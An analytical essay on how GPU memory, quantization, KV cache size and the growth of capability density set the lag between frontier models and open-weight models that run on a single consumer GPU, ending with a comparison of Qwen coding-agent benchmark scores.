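# Projecting the agentic capability of models that run on consumer GPUs

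## Model size, GPU memory and the arithmetic of the lag

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is usually given as the number of parameters in billions (B). The most capable models at any date, called the frontier, run in the data centres of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Other models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The smaller open-weight models run at home on a consumer GPU, a single graphics card sold for gaming.

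The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching some capability and a model on one consumer GPU matching it. The memory of consumer GPUs limits how many parameters a home user can run, and it grows slowly. Developers get more capability out of each parameter every year. In the simplest model of the lag, these gains do not shrink it year after year, because frontier developers get more out of each parameter too.

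An agentic task requires a model to use tools over many steps. To fix a bug in a code repository, for example, a model lists the files, opens some of them, edits a few lines, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, possibly dozens of times. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out each action and returns the result as text. The GPU's memory has to hold this text as well as the model.

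### What fits on a 32 GB card

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* specification lists 32 GB of memory for the company's top gaming card. Three things share that space: the parameters (also called weights), a working record of the text so far, and some overhead for the software. The weights are the easiest to work out:

memory for weights in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly release models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. A 32B model then needs 64 GB, twice what the card has. Quantization reduces this by rounding each parameter to a value that takes fewer bits. The same model needs 32 GB at 8 bits, which fills the card, and 16 GB at 4 bits. Rounding loses some information, so quality can suffer. "4-bit" files actually use slightly more than 4 bits per parameter, because they also store scaling factors and usually keep some parts of the model at higher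 precision. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses 0.54 bytes per parameter, or about 4.3 bits, as a typical value.

The record of the text so far is called the KV cache. For each token, it stores numbers called keys and values, which the model computes in each attention layer and uses again when processing later tokens. Storing them avoids recomputing them for every new token, but the cache grows with the length of the text. The size per token is two (one key and one value) × attention layers × key-value heads per layer × numbers per head × bytes per number. *How much VRAM do you need for a local LLM?* (Popular AI, 2026) works this out for Qwen2.5 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 256 KiB per token. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a GiB is about 1.07 GB.) Going from a context of about 4,000 tokens to one of about 32,000 should therefore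 add 7 GiB. Popular AI is a blog that earns commission on links to hardware, but the calculation is easy to check and agrees with measurements it cites from the site LeanLM. At 4 bits, the model took 19.9 GiB with the short context and 27.2 GiB with the long one. At 8 bits, it took 33.5 GiB even with the short context, too much for a 32 GB card.

Epoch AI calculates the largest model that fits in the 32 GB. It converts the 32 GB to 29.8 GiB, then subtracts 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token context and 2 GiB for overhead, leaving about 21 GiB for weights. That is enough for a model of about 40B parameters at 4 bits. The 8-bit and 16-bit limits in the last row below use the same allowances; the other rows count only the weights.

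| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 14B | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| 32B | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Largest model for a 32 GB card, with cache and overhead | about 11B | about 23B | about 40B |

The 40B figure could be too high or too low. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens of output, and that its assumed cache would then grow to 15 GiB. With the same total memory, that lowers the ceiling to about 25B. Agents that read whole files and test logs can need far more context than that. But Epoch AI's assumed cache works out to about 845 KiB per token at 8 bits, over six times what Qwen2.5 32B would need at that precision, and newer designs need even less. According to the specification from Qwen, Alibaba's model group, only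 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6-27B use ordinary attention, with four key-value heads of 256 numbers each. The other layers use a form of attention whose memory use does not grow with the text. The cache therefore takes 64 KiB per token at 16 bits. The model's full context of 262,144 tokens would take 16 GiB, slightly too much alongside 13.6 GiB of weights and the overhead, but half of that context fits comfortably. For an agent on a consumer GPU, the model's architecture can therefore matter about as much as its size.

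### Why the model has to stay on the card

A model can also run from a home computer's ordinary system memory, which is often larger than the graphics card's memory, but it runs slowly there. Producing one token requires reading all of a standard model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can generate text. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives the RTX 5090's bandwidth as up to 1.8 TB per second. A 27B model takes 14.6 GB at 4 bits, so the card could generate at most about 120 tokens per second. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) reports that a 4-bit 27B model running from system memory on an ordinary processor generated 2.36 tokens per second on a desktop machine with a 2022 chip and 0.62 on one with a 2018 mobile chip.

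These speeds may be acceptable for summarising documents overnight, the use that *Capacity over TFLOPS* discusses. But an agent that writes 20,000 tokens during a task would need just under three minutes at best on the graphics card, nearly two and a half hours on the faster of the two processors, and about nine hours on the slower one. These times exclude reading files and tool outputs at each step. Users can also split a model between the card and system memory, known as offloading, which causes part of this slowdown. For practical agentic work, GPU memory is therefore the limit that matters.

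A dense model uses every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. All of the parameters have to sit in memory, but only the active ones determine how much the hardware has to read and compute per token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight mixture-of-experts models. The larger has 116.8B total parameters and 5.1B active, and the smaller has 20.9B total and 3.6B active. OpenAI stores the expert weights at 4.25 bits each, which reduces the files to 60.8 and 12.8 GiB. The smaller model runs in 16 GB of memory. The larger fits on a single 80 GB data-centre card but not on a 32 GB card without offloading, even though it activates fewer parameters per token than a typical small dense model.

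The largest open-weight models are much further from fitting on a consumer GPU. In a talk posted online by the conference series AI Engineer (2026), the speaker gives the example of GLM-5.2, which has 744B total and 40B active parameters. At exactly 4 bits, its weights alone take 372 GB, which would require twelve RTX 5090s. The speaker suggests a workstation or a server with eight professional cards. An open-weight model may therefore be far too large to run at home, and the lag here concerns only models that can.

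### Deriving the lag

Comparing models of different sizes and dates requires a measure of capability per parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called capability density. Xiao and colleagues take a fixed family of reference models, all trained in the same way, and estimate how their score on a set of tests rises with size. Any other model's effective parameter size is the size a reference model would need to get the same score, and its density is that effective size divided by its actual size. A 4B model that scores like a 12B reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues find that the highest density among open-weight models grows exponentially, doubling about every 3.3 months in their 2024 data.

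The lag follows in a few lines. Suppose that the best available density at any date is the same for models of all sizes, and that it doubles every T months. A frontier model with N_F parameters comes out at some date. Its effective size is the density on that date times N_F. Some months later a consumer model with N_C parameters comes out, and its effective size is the density on the later date times N_C. The consumer model matches the older frontier model when these two products are equal, which means that density must have grown by a factor of N_F / N_C in the meantime. Growth by that factor takes log₂(N_F / N_C) doublings, so:

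lag = T × log₂(N_F / N_C)

where N_F is the frontier size at the earlier date and N_C the consumer size at the later one. The choice of reference model drops out, since only the growth in density matters and not its level.

Suppose a frontier model has 1,024B parameters, a consumer GPU can hold a 32B model, and the number of parameters needed to match the frontier model halves every T = 3.5 months. Going from 1,024B to 32B takes five halvings, so a model that fits on the card would match the frontier model after 5 × 3.5 = 17.5 months.

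### What moves the lag and what does not

By the time the 32B model arrives, the frontier has also had 17.5 months of progress. A new 1,024B model built at that point has 32 times the density of the old one, so its effective size is again 32 times that of the consumer model, and the home user has to wait another 17.5 months to match it. Density growth at a constant rate therefore improves the home model but leaves the lag unchanged. A faster rate would shorten the lag.

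| Change to the example | Lag |
|---|---|
| None (1,024B against 32B, T = 3.5 months) | 17.5 months |
| Frontier models double in size | 21 months |
| Consumer models double in size | 14 months |
| Both double | 17.5 months |
| T falls to 2.5 months | 12.5 months |
| T rises to 7 months | 35 months |

Each of these changes shifts the lag only once. If NVIDIA doubled the memory of its top card, the lag would fall by about T months and then stay at the new level. The gain might be somewhat larger, because the cache and overhead need not double along with the card's memory. On Epoch AI's allowances for them, a 64 GB card has room for a model of about 100B parameters, 2.4 times the present ceiling. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit weights has the same effect as doubling the memory. The lag will keep shrinking only if density growth keeps accelerating or the ratio of frontier size to consumer size keeps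 falling. Xiao and colleagues find that density grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 than before it. Under the formula, an acceleration of that size cuts any lag by a third, after which the lag is constant again.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. Under the "access effect", a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. Under the "performance effect", a given budget buys more performance, including for the biggest spenders. They conclude that capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead, and that the lead widens if the leaders raise their spending faster than everyone else. The argument for a constant lag is much the same, with the number of parameters a developer can afford to run in place of the training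 budget.

Pilz and colleagues also make an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling, because there the leaders gain little from further progress and the others catch up. Their example is handwritten digit recognition, where accuracy has been above 99% since the early 2000s. Some agentic tasks may be similar. Once a home model repairs routine bugs almost every time, it makes little difference to its user that a frontier model has an effective size 32 times larger. The gap in scores on a fixed benchmark will also close eventually, even while the lag on harder tasks is unchanged. Pilz and colleagues also note that a leader who publishes a model's parameters lets others skip the cost of training it. The owner of a 32 GB card needs the parameters to be published, but also needs them to fit in the card's memory.

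### The inputs and the assumptions

The formula needs the size of frontier models, which frontier developers mostly do not publish. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), which compares small models with frontier ones by score per billion parameters, lists "N/A" for every frontier system. Epoch AI's table of 25 frontier entries from 2023 to 2025 gives a parameter count for only one, GPT-4, at 1.8 trillion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) instead estimates size by testing how many facts a model can recall, on the theory that this depends mainly on size, and calibrates the result on 93 open-weight models of known size. It finds a cluster of proprietary models at around 2 trillion parameters. These are "open-model-equivalent" sizes rather than true counts, and the 90% prediction band spans a factor of about 3.2. An error of that factor moves the lag by 1.7 doublings, or almost six months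 at T = 3.5. This is tolerable, and it is not larger because the lag depends on the logarithm of frontier size. The lag is directly proportional to T, so it is more sensitive to errors in T.

It is also unclear whether the formula should use total or active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. Epoch AI notes that such models do better than dense models with the same number of active parameters and worse than dense models with the same total, so the right number lies somewhere between the two, and the range can be wide. By Alibaba Cloud's own figures, its dense Qwen3.6-27B scores 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in code repositories. Its earlier Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 397B total and 17B active parameters, scores 76.2. The newer model therefore overcame a size disadvantage of almost four doublings if size means total parameters, but no disadvantage if it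 means active parameters, since it has more of those.

Epoch AI's measurements provide a rough check on the worked example, which gives a lag of 17.5 months. Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on a consumer card with the frontier on four general measures up to August 2025, and found average lags of 6 to 12 months. With T at 3.5 months, those lags correspond to a size ratio of only about 3 to 11, so at least one of the example's assumptions must be wrong for those measures. Frontier models may effectively be smaller than a trillion parameters, or density may double faster than every 3.5 months. Epoch AI cautions that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the real-world lag may be somewhat longer than the one it measured. One of the four measures, a ranking based on users' votes between anonymous answers, also shows consumer models improving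 faster than the frontier (125 points a year against 80), which would be unexpected if the lag were constant.

A likely cause of the discrepancy is the assumption that density is equal at all sizes. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model in their sample, was not the densest. They explain that developers rarely have the computing resources and data to train a very large model as thoroughly as a small one. If a frontier model has only a quarter of the best density at the time, the example needs two fewer doublings and the lag falls to 10.5 months, within Epoch AI's range. But frontier companies also have more money and unpublished methods, so their models could be denser than the best open ones, in which case the lag would be longer than the formula gives.

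The density measurements may also not apply to agentic tasks. Xiao and colleagues used five benchmarks of exam questions, reasoning and mathematics problems, and short programming exercises. They tested only base models, which have not had the later training that teaches models to follow instructions, and developers teach tool use largely during that later training. Progress on long tasks could be faster or slower than progress on exam questions. If density for agentic tasks doubled every 7 months instead of every 3.5, the lag in the example would be almost three years.

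The formula gives a finite lag for any pair of sizes, which cannot hold forever. Doubling every 3.5 months means growth by a factor of about 1,250 in three years, at which point a model with 26 million parameters would match today's best 32B model, including its factual knowledge. There must be a size floor, a parameter count below which a given capability cannot be reached however good the training, and floors probably differ between capabilities. A floor well below 32B doesn't affect home users for now. But if some agentic task needs 100B parameters, waiting will not bring it to a 32 GB card at 4 bits, and running it at home would require more memory or fewer bits per parameter.

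## Trend studies of capability per parameter

Any projection of the lag depends on T, the time the best capability density takes to double. The best-known estimate comes from the densing law of Xiao and colleagues, who revised T from 3.3 months in their 2024 preprint to 3.5 months in the later journal version. If density doubles every 3.5 months, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of 2^(12/3.5), or about 11, every year. Other estimates of the yearly gain in AI efficiency range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

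### How Xiao and colleagues estimate density

Training reference models of every size would cost as much as training frontier models, so Xiao and colleagues trained small ones, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and extrapolated.

They begin with loss rather than scores. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct text, in this case the answers to benchmark questions. It falls smoothly as models grow, even where scores barely move. They describe the loss L of the reference models as

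L = a / N^α + b / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other four letters are constants that they fit to the data. The first term is the loss that comes from limited size and the second is the loss that comes from limited data.

The next step turns a loss into a score. Weak models score no better than guessing, then scores rise steeply as the loss falls, and then they level off near the maximum. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, describes this:

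S = d + c / (1 + e^(γ(L − l)))

Here d is the lowest score, c is the distance from the lowest score to the highest, l is the loss at the midpoint and γ sets how steep the curve is. Xiao and colleagues fit this curve on MiniCPM-3 models below 4B parameters, including unfinished versions saved during training. The curve then gave good predictions of the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters.

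With both curves in hand, they can start from any model's benchmark score and work backwards. The sigmoid gives the loss that corresponds to the score:

L = l + (1/γ) × ln(c / (S − d) − 1)

and the loss curve gives the size of the reference model that would have this loss:

effective size = (a / (L − b / D₀^β))^(1/α)

D₀ is the amount of text that the imagined reference model trains on, which Xiao and colleagues set at 1 trillion tokens. A model's density is its effective parameter count (the size the reference model would need to match its performance) divided by its actual parameter count.

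Finally, they plot density against release date, keep the models that set a new record, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the record density:

ln(record density) = A × t + B

The variable t is the number of days since Meta released Llama-1, an open-weight model, in February 2023. Llama-1 has a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reach about 3. One version of the preprint gives A as 0.0073 per day, so density doubles every ln(2) / 0.0073 = 95 days, or 3.1 months. The line fits well, with an R² of 0.912. The usual figure for the preprint is 3.3 months from 29 base models, and *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites it that way.

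The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it covers 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and finds a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Adding 22 models to the earlier version barely changed the result, and if anything the trend slowed slightly. At the newer rate, the best density would increase about 170-fold over those 26 months.

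Xiao and colleagues measured the 50% acceleration after ChatGPT's release on only one benchmark, MMLU, where the doubling time fell from about 144 days to 95. The acceleration would have to continue for the lag to keep shrinking, but the slightly longer doubling time in the journal version is no evidence that it did.

### Problems with the measurement

The reference models are much smaller than the models they are used to measure. A 9B model with a density of 3 has an effective size of 27B, more than 30 times the largest reference model. The successful prediction for two larger models tested only the curve from loss to score, not whether the curve from size to loss holds at 27B or 400B. If the true curve departs from the fitted one at those sizes, the estimated densities will be off, and by more for the more capable models. Because those models are also newer, the estimated growth rate would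 be biased too.

The five benchmarks are MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), BBH (reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (short Python functions). They all date from 2020 to 2022, and none requires a model to use tools or recover from its own mistakes. They are also close to saturation for recent models, which makes the inversion sensitive to small differences in score. If the sigmoid runs from 0 to 100%, an increase from 97% to 98% implies ten times as large a fall in loss as an increase from 50% to 51%. A slightly lucky result near the top can therefore add a lot to a model's effective size.

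Many of the scores come from developers' own technical reports, which Xiao and colleagues prefer where they exist. Developers choose prompts and settings that suit their models, and test questions may also have leaked into the training data. Xiao and colleagues left out models with later instruction training partly because of this possible leakage. They acknowledge that many developers now mix similar material into the main training run, but do not solve the problem.

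Fitting the line only to record-setters makes this worse. A model trained on the test questions sets a record that uncontaminated models then have to beat. Even without contamination, the highest of many noisy estimates tends to rise as developers release more models. The research team also has a stake in the results because it develops the MiniCPM series, which supplies both the curve relating loss to score and one of the densest models in the preprint.

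A constant error in density has no effect on T, so only errors that grow over time matter. The journal's trend amounts to 7.4 doublings in 26 months. If leaked questions and benchmark tuning had doubled the apparent density of the newest models relative to the oldest, the true number would be 6.4, and T would be about 4 months. If they had inflated it tenfold, T would be about 6.3 months. A tenfold error seems to me too large to assume without evidence, but it isn't absurd for models whose developers optimise heavily for these five tests.

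Effective size also assumes that larger reference models do better. Tan and colleagues argue that this fails for some security tasks, because a larger model is better at guessing what a corrupted input should have been and so misses the signs of an attack. In their comparison of twelve models, safety-assessment scores peaked at an intermediate size. This is weak evidence, because the models came from different developers and differ in much more than size, and the formula that predicts the peak is partly an assumption. Where scores do peak, however, two reference sizes match the same score, so density has no single value.

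Xiao and colleagues' preprint also compares five compressed models with their originals, and only one was denser. Compression methods include pruning, which removes parts of a trained model, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Many people expect both to raise density, since they aim to keep the capability with fewer parameters. Three of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-minitron-4B, derive from Llama-3.1-8B, and the other two, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, derive from Gemma-2-27B. The denser one was Gemma-2-9B. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers did not train the other four for long enough after shrinking them. If so, a home user can't count on a dense small model appearing soon after every good large one, because someone has to pay for the extra training.

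### How much more training data can do

Density rises when a developer finds a better algorithm, but also when the developer trains the same model on more text. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth to larger and better training sets. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3, released 14 months later, on 15 trillion.

The Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, gives a sense of how large this effect could be. It has the same form as the loss curve above plus a constant, and the constant cancels out here. With their values, the part of the loss that depends on size and data is

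406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

An 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has a size term of 0.1745 and a data term of 0.0840, which add up to 0.2585. A reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens has a data term of 0.1793, so its size term must be 0.2585 − 0.1793 = 0.0792 to match that total. Solving 406.4 / N^0.34 = 0.0792 gives N of about 82B. The 8B model therefore has a density of about 82/8, or roughly 10, even though its algorithm is no better than the reference model's.

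The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Actual size | Training tokens | Effective size | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1 trillion | 8B | 1 |
| 8B | 5 trillion | 32B | 3.9 |
| 8B | 15 trillion | 82B | 10 |
| 8B | 30 trillion | 150B | 19 |
| 1B | 15 trillion | 2.5B | 2.5 |
| 32B | 15 trillion | about 14,000B | about 450 |
| 70B | 15 trillion | infinite | infinite |

An 8B model trained on Llama-1's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a density of 1.3. Training it on 15 trillion tokens instead would double its density almost three times. A trend of one doubling every 3.5 months predicts four doublings over the 14 months between the two Llama generations, so in this illustration more data could account for most of the density growth.

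This kind of progress requires more training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the 8B model takes almost 50% more of it than the 82B reference model it matches (8 × 15 = 120 against 82 × 1). The developer uses more compute in training so that users can run a smaller model.

More training data also brings diminishing returns. Going from 1 to 15 trillion tokens lowers the 8B model's loss by 0.095, but unlimited further data could lower it by only another 0.084, because the size term stays at 0.1745 regardless of the amount of data. Yet effective size keeps growing quickly in the table, and for the 70B model it becomes infinite. This happens because the reference models are trained on 1 trillion tokens, so their loss can't fall below 0.1793 even with infinitely many parameters. As another model's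 loss approaches that limit, the reference size needed to match it goes to infinity, and below that limit no reference model can match it. A very high density may therefore mean only that the model's loss is close to the limit.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of real densities. The constants describe loss on ordinary text, not on benchmark answers. According to Tan and colleagues, DeepMind fitted them on models of up to 16B parameters and at most 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the largest amount in the fit. The results are also very sensitive to the data term. Halving it would reduce the effective size of the 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens from 82B to 20B. The formula would also make Llama-3.1-405B infinitely dense, whereas Xiao and colleagues found it less dense than some small models, so their own constants must be quite different. Even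 so, part of the measured growth comes from longer training, and training can't keep getting longer at the same pace forever.

### Other measurements of size at equal score

One can also record the smallest model that reaches a fixed score, without using reference models. Scientific American reports an example from the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540B parameters, and by 2024 a 3.8B model had done so. The required parameter count therefore fell by a factor of 142 in about two years, or by half every 3.4 months. This agrees with the densing law, which is encouraging because the method needs no loss curve or extrapolation. However, both results use MMLU, and two models are very few for a trend.

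Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, uses far more models in *Small models, big threats*. He took scores for over 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, and averaged each model's scores on six tests, including BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. For each date, he took all the models above a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, this size shrank about tenfold in a year, halving every 3.6 months. The trends on individual tests were similar.

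This measure is indirect because the 25th percentile depends on which models people upload. A wave of modified copies of one good small model would lower it without any further progress. The data are also older than the January 2026 date suggests. The newest Llama release in the sample is 3.3, from December 2024, and the highest average score on the leaderboard was 52%, so the year measured is probably 2024. Puri's estimate is therefore a useful second estimate for the period Xiao and colleagues studied, but it can't show whether the trend held in 2026.

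The rate also differs between subjects. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score that the best 2% of models reach at each size and date. In the latest period, that score for 13B models is about 94% on the hardest MATH problems but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, which tests more knowledge. Larger models keep a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro even after later training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports no density growth on pure factual recall. A density averaged over several benchmarks therefore combines fast progress on mathematics with slower progress on knowledge. How fast small models catch up on agentic tasks may depend on how much those tasks resemble mathematics.

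AIMultiple's *Intelligence Density* runs into October 2026, but it gives no reason to revise T in either direction. It covers 99 models and divides their benchmark scores by the resources they consume, namely active parameters, training compute and price. The resulting index rises from 100 in 2023 to 155 in 2024, 715 in 2025 and 1,468 in 2026, or about 2.4-fold a year. However, the index switches from easier to harder benchmarks. For the step from 2024 to 2025 it uses the harder group, on which the yearly average rose by 361%, compared with 48% on the easier group. Score divided by resources is also quite a different measure from the number of parameters needed to reach a fixed score. Once models score 90%, their scores can hardly rise, so nearly all further progress on the index has to come from using fewer resources.

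### Training compute and price

Most research on AI efficiency concerns training compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combine about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on one scale, giving each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Comparing capability with training compute, they find that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, halving every 4.6 months.

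That figure measures compute and the densing law's 3.5 months measures parameters, so the two are not directly comparable even though they look close. If developers scale parameters and training data together, compute grows with the square of model size. Using six times less compute then means using only about 2.4 times fewer parameters, which puts T at around 9 months. The densing law's factor of 11 a year is more than four times larger. Longer training of small models probably explains some of the gap, along with distillation, data written by larger models, and tuning to the benchmarks. A T of 9 months would also be hard to reconcile with the lags of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured on consumer GPUs, unless frontier models were only about twice the size of consumer ones. The 3.5-month figure fits small open models better.

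Ho and colleagues study models at the frontier. Developers behind it can progress faster, because they know that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of existing models. An informal online analysis measured this catch-up progress for models released between 2023 and 2025 by tracking how the least training compute used to reach each capability level fell over time. It fell by a factor of about 16 a year for the median capability level and about 60 a year in a weighted average. Estimates for single levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 a year. The author's overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, but the author warns that the work was quick and could contain major mistakes.

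One comparison from that analysis shows why gains in training-compute efficiency are a poor guide to memory savings. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model is a mixture-of-experts model with 3B active parameters and 30B in total, so the memory needed for the weights fell only by a factor of 2.4. At that rate, total size would halve about every six months.

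Efficiency gains may also depend on the scale of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a factor of 10, and other studies added less than another factor of 10. Their summary, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, attributes 91% of the gains at 2025 frontier scale to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. These are the move to the transformer architecture, which nearly all current language models use, and the better balance of model size and data that came with Chinchilla.

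They conclude that the rate of progress depends strongly on the baseline algorithm, and can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another. This is a problem for the densing law, which uses one family of small reference models as its baseline. It is also a problem for the constant-lag argument, because if new methods help large models more than small ones, density grows faster at the frontier than at 32B parameters and the lag gets longer.

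In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) find that across 809 models from 2022 to 2025, training compute explains 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. Developers' own efficiency advantages matter more below it. Frontier developers seem to advance mainly by using more compute. Some of that compute may go into larger models, which would lengthen the lag between frontier models and those that run on consumer GPUs, but developers can also use more compute by training a model of the same size for longer.

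Price is the other common measure. Xiao and colleagues note that the price of a million tokens at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a factor of about 28 per year. Token prices overstate the fall in cost, however, when newer models write more tokens per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025, and estimates that the cost of achieving a given score on science and mathematics questions falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

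Some of this fall in cost comes from competition between sellers and from cheaper hardware. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues look only at open-weight models, where any company can offer the same model and margins should be thin, and adjust for the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline averages about a factor of 3 a year, but it varies widely with the score. The cost of achieving the highest scores on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest scores.

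*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this price figure with an older Epoch AI estimate for training compute and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three imply halving times of 6 to 8 months. The match means less than it seems to, because the price figure is for running a model and the Epoch AI figure is for training one.

| What falls, for the same capability | Factor per year | Halving time |
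|---|---|---|
| Parameters, densing law (journal version) | 11 | 3.5 months |
| Parameters, smallest model above 60% on MMLU | 12 | 3.4 months |
| Parameters, 25th percentile of open models | 10 | 3.6 months |
| Training compute, frontier models | 6 | 4.6 months |
| Training compute, catch-up | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months |
| Price of running a benchmark | 5 to 10 | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Same, open models, without hardware gains | 3 | 7.6 months |

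Only the parameter rows can go directly into the lag formula as T. The last row still matters to home users because it roughly tracks how many calculations a model needs to finish a task. It falls more slowly than parameter counts, perhaps partly because newer models reason at length. A small reasoning model needs less memory for weights, but its longer KV cache takes up some of the memory saved, and each answer takes longer.

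The densing law does not account for small models that match larger ones by reasoning for longer. Xiao and colleagues used only simple prompts, and they suggest that a future version of the law should compare the computation needed to reach an answer instead of the number of parameters. The 2026 studies by Puri and AIMultiple do not make that comparison. Until a study does, the law's 3.5-month figure describes how quickly models shrink on short tests, without counting the extra reasoning they need.

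## Whether the trend holds on agentic tasks

Released models can show whether the density trend carries over from short tests to agentic tasks. If it does, small models should trail the frontier by about the same amount of time on agentic tasks as on exam questions.

### The lag on consumer cards

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a consumer GPU lag the best models overall by 6 to 12 months, based on four measures. For each measure, it fitted one trend line to the best scores of models that fit on a consumer GPU and another to the best scores of any model, then took the average distance in time between the two lines.

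| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks combined, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions from many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | Users' votes between anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

The first three lags are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. LMArena gives by far the longest lag and is the only measure without a fixed list of questions, so developers can't train on the answers, though they can still train a model to write in a style that voters like. The longer lag fits Epoch AI's warning about small models tuned to benchmarks, and suggests that the real lag in mid-2025 was closer to twelve months than to six.

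Epoch AI counted models of up to 28B parameters while the 24 GB RTX 4090 was NVIDIA's top gaming card, and up to 40B once the RTX 5090 replaced it. This increase is about half a doubling, equivalent to 1.8 months of lag at T = 3.5. It may also partly explain why consumer models rose surprisingly fast in the LMArena votes, since the later models could be larger.

None of the four measures mainly tests agentic work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's research through the end of October 2026, includes no newer consumer-GPU study. But a rough update is possible using scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35B total parameters, so it fits under the 40B limit. Alibaba's hosted version came out in late February 2026 and has an ECI of 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3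 in April 2025, so on these figures the small model trailed the frontier by at least ten months.

The small model's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 141.0 to 151.4 that includes the 150.0 GPT-5 reached in August 2025. If the two models' true scores were equal, the lag was only about six and a half months. Still, the result gives no sign that the lag shrank after the 2025 study.

### A 27B model against a 397B one

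Alibaba's Qwen models offer a more direct test on agentic tasks. The Qwen team released the dense Qwen3.6-27B in April 2026 and claims in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* that it beats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, released in February, on every major coding benchmark. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B*, a copy of the model card that the developers published with the model, gives the full scores. The smaller model leads on all ten coding-agent tests but not on most of the other tests.

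| Test | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 80.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6 | 52.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| SkillsBench | 27.2 | 30.0 | 48.2 | 45.3 |
| NL2Repo | 27.3 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 43.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.1 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 89.5 |
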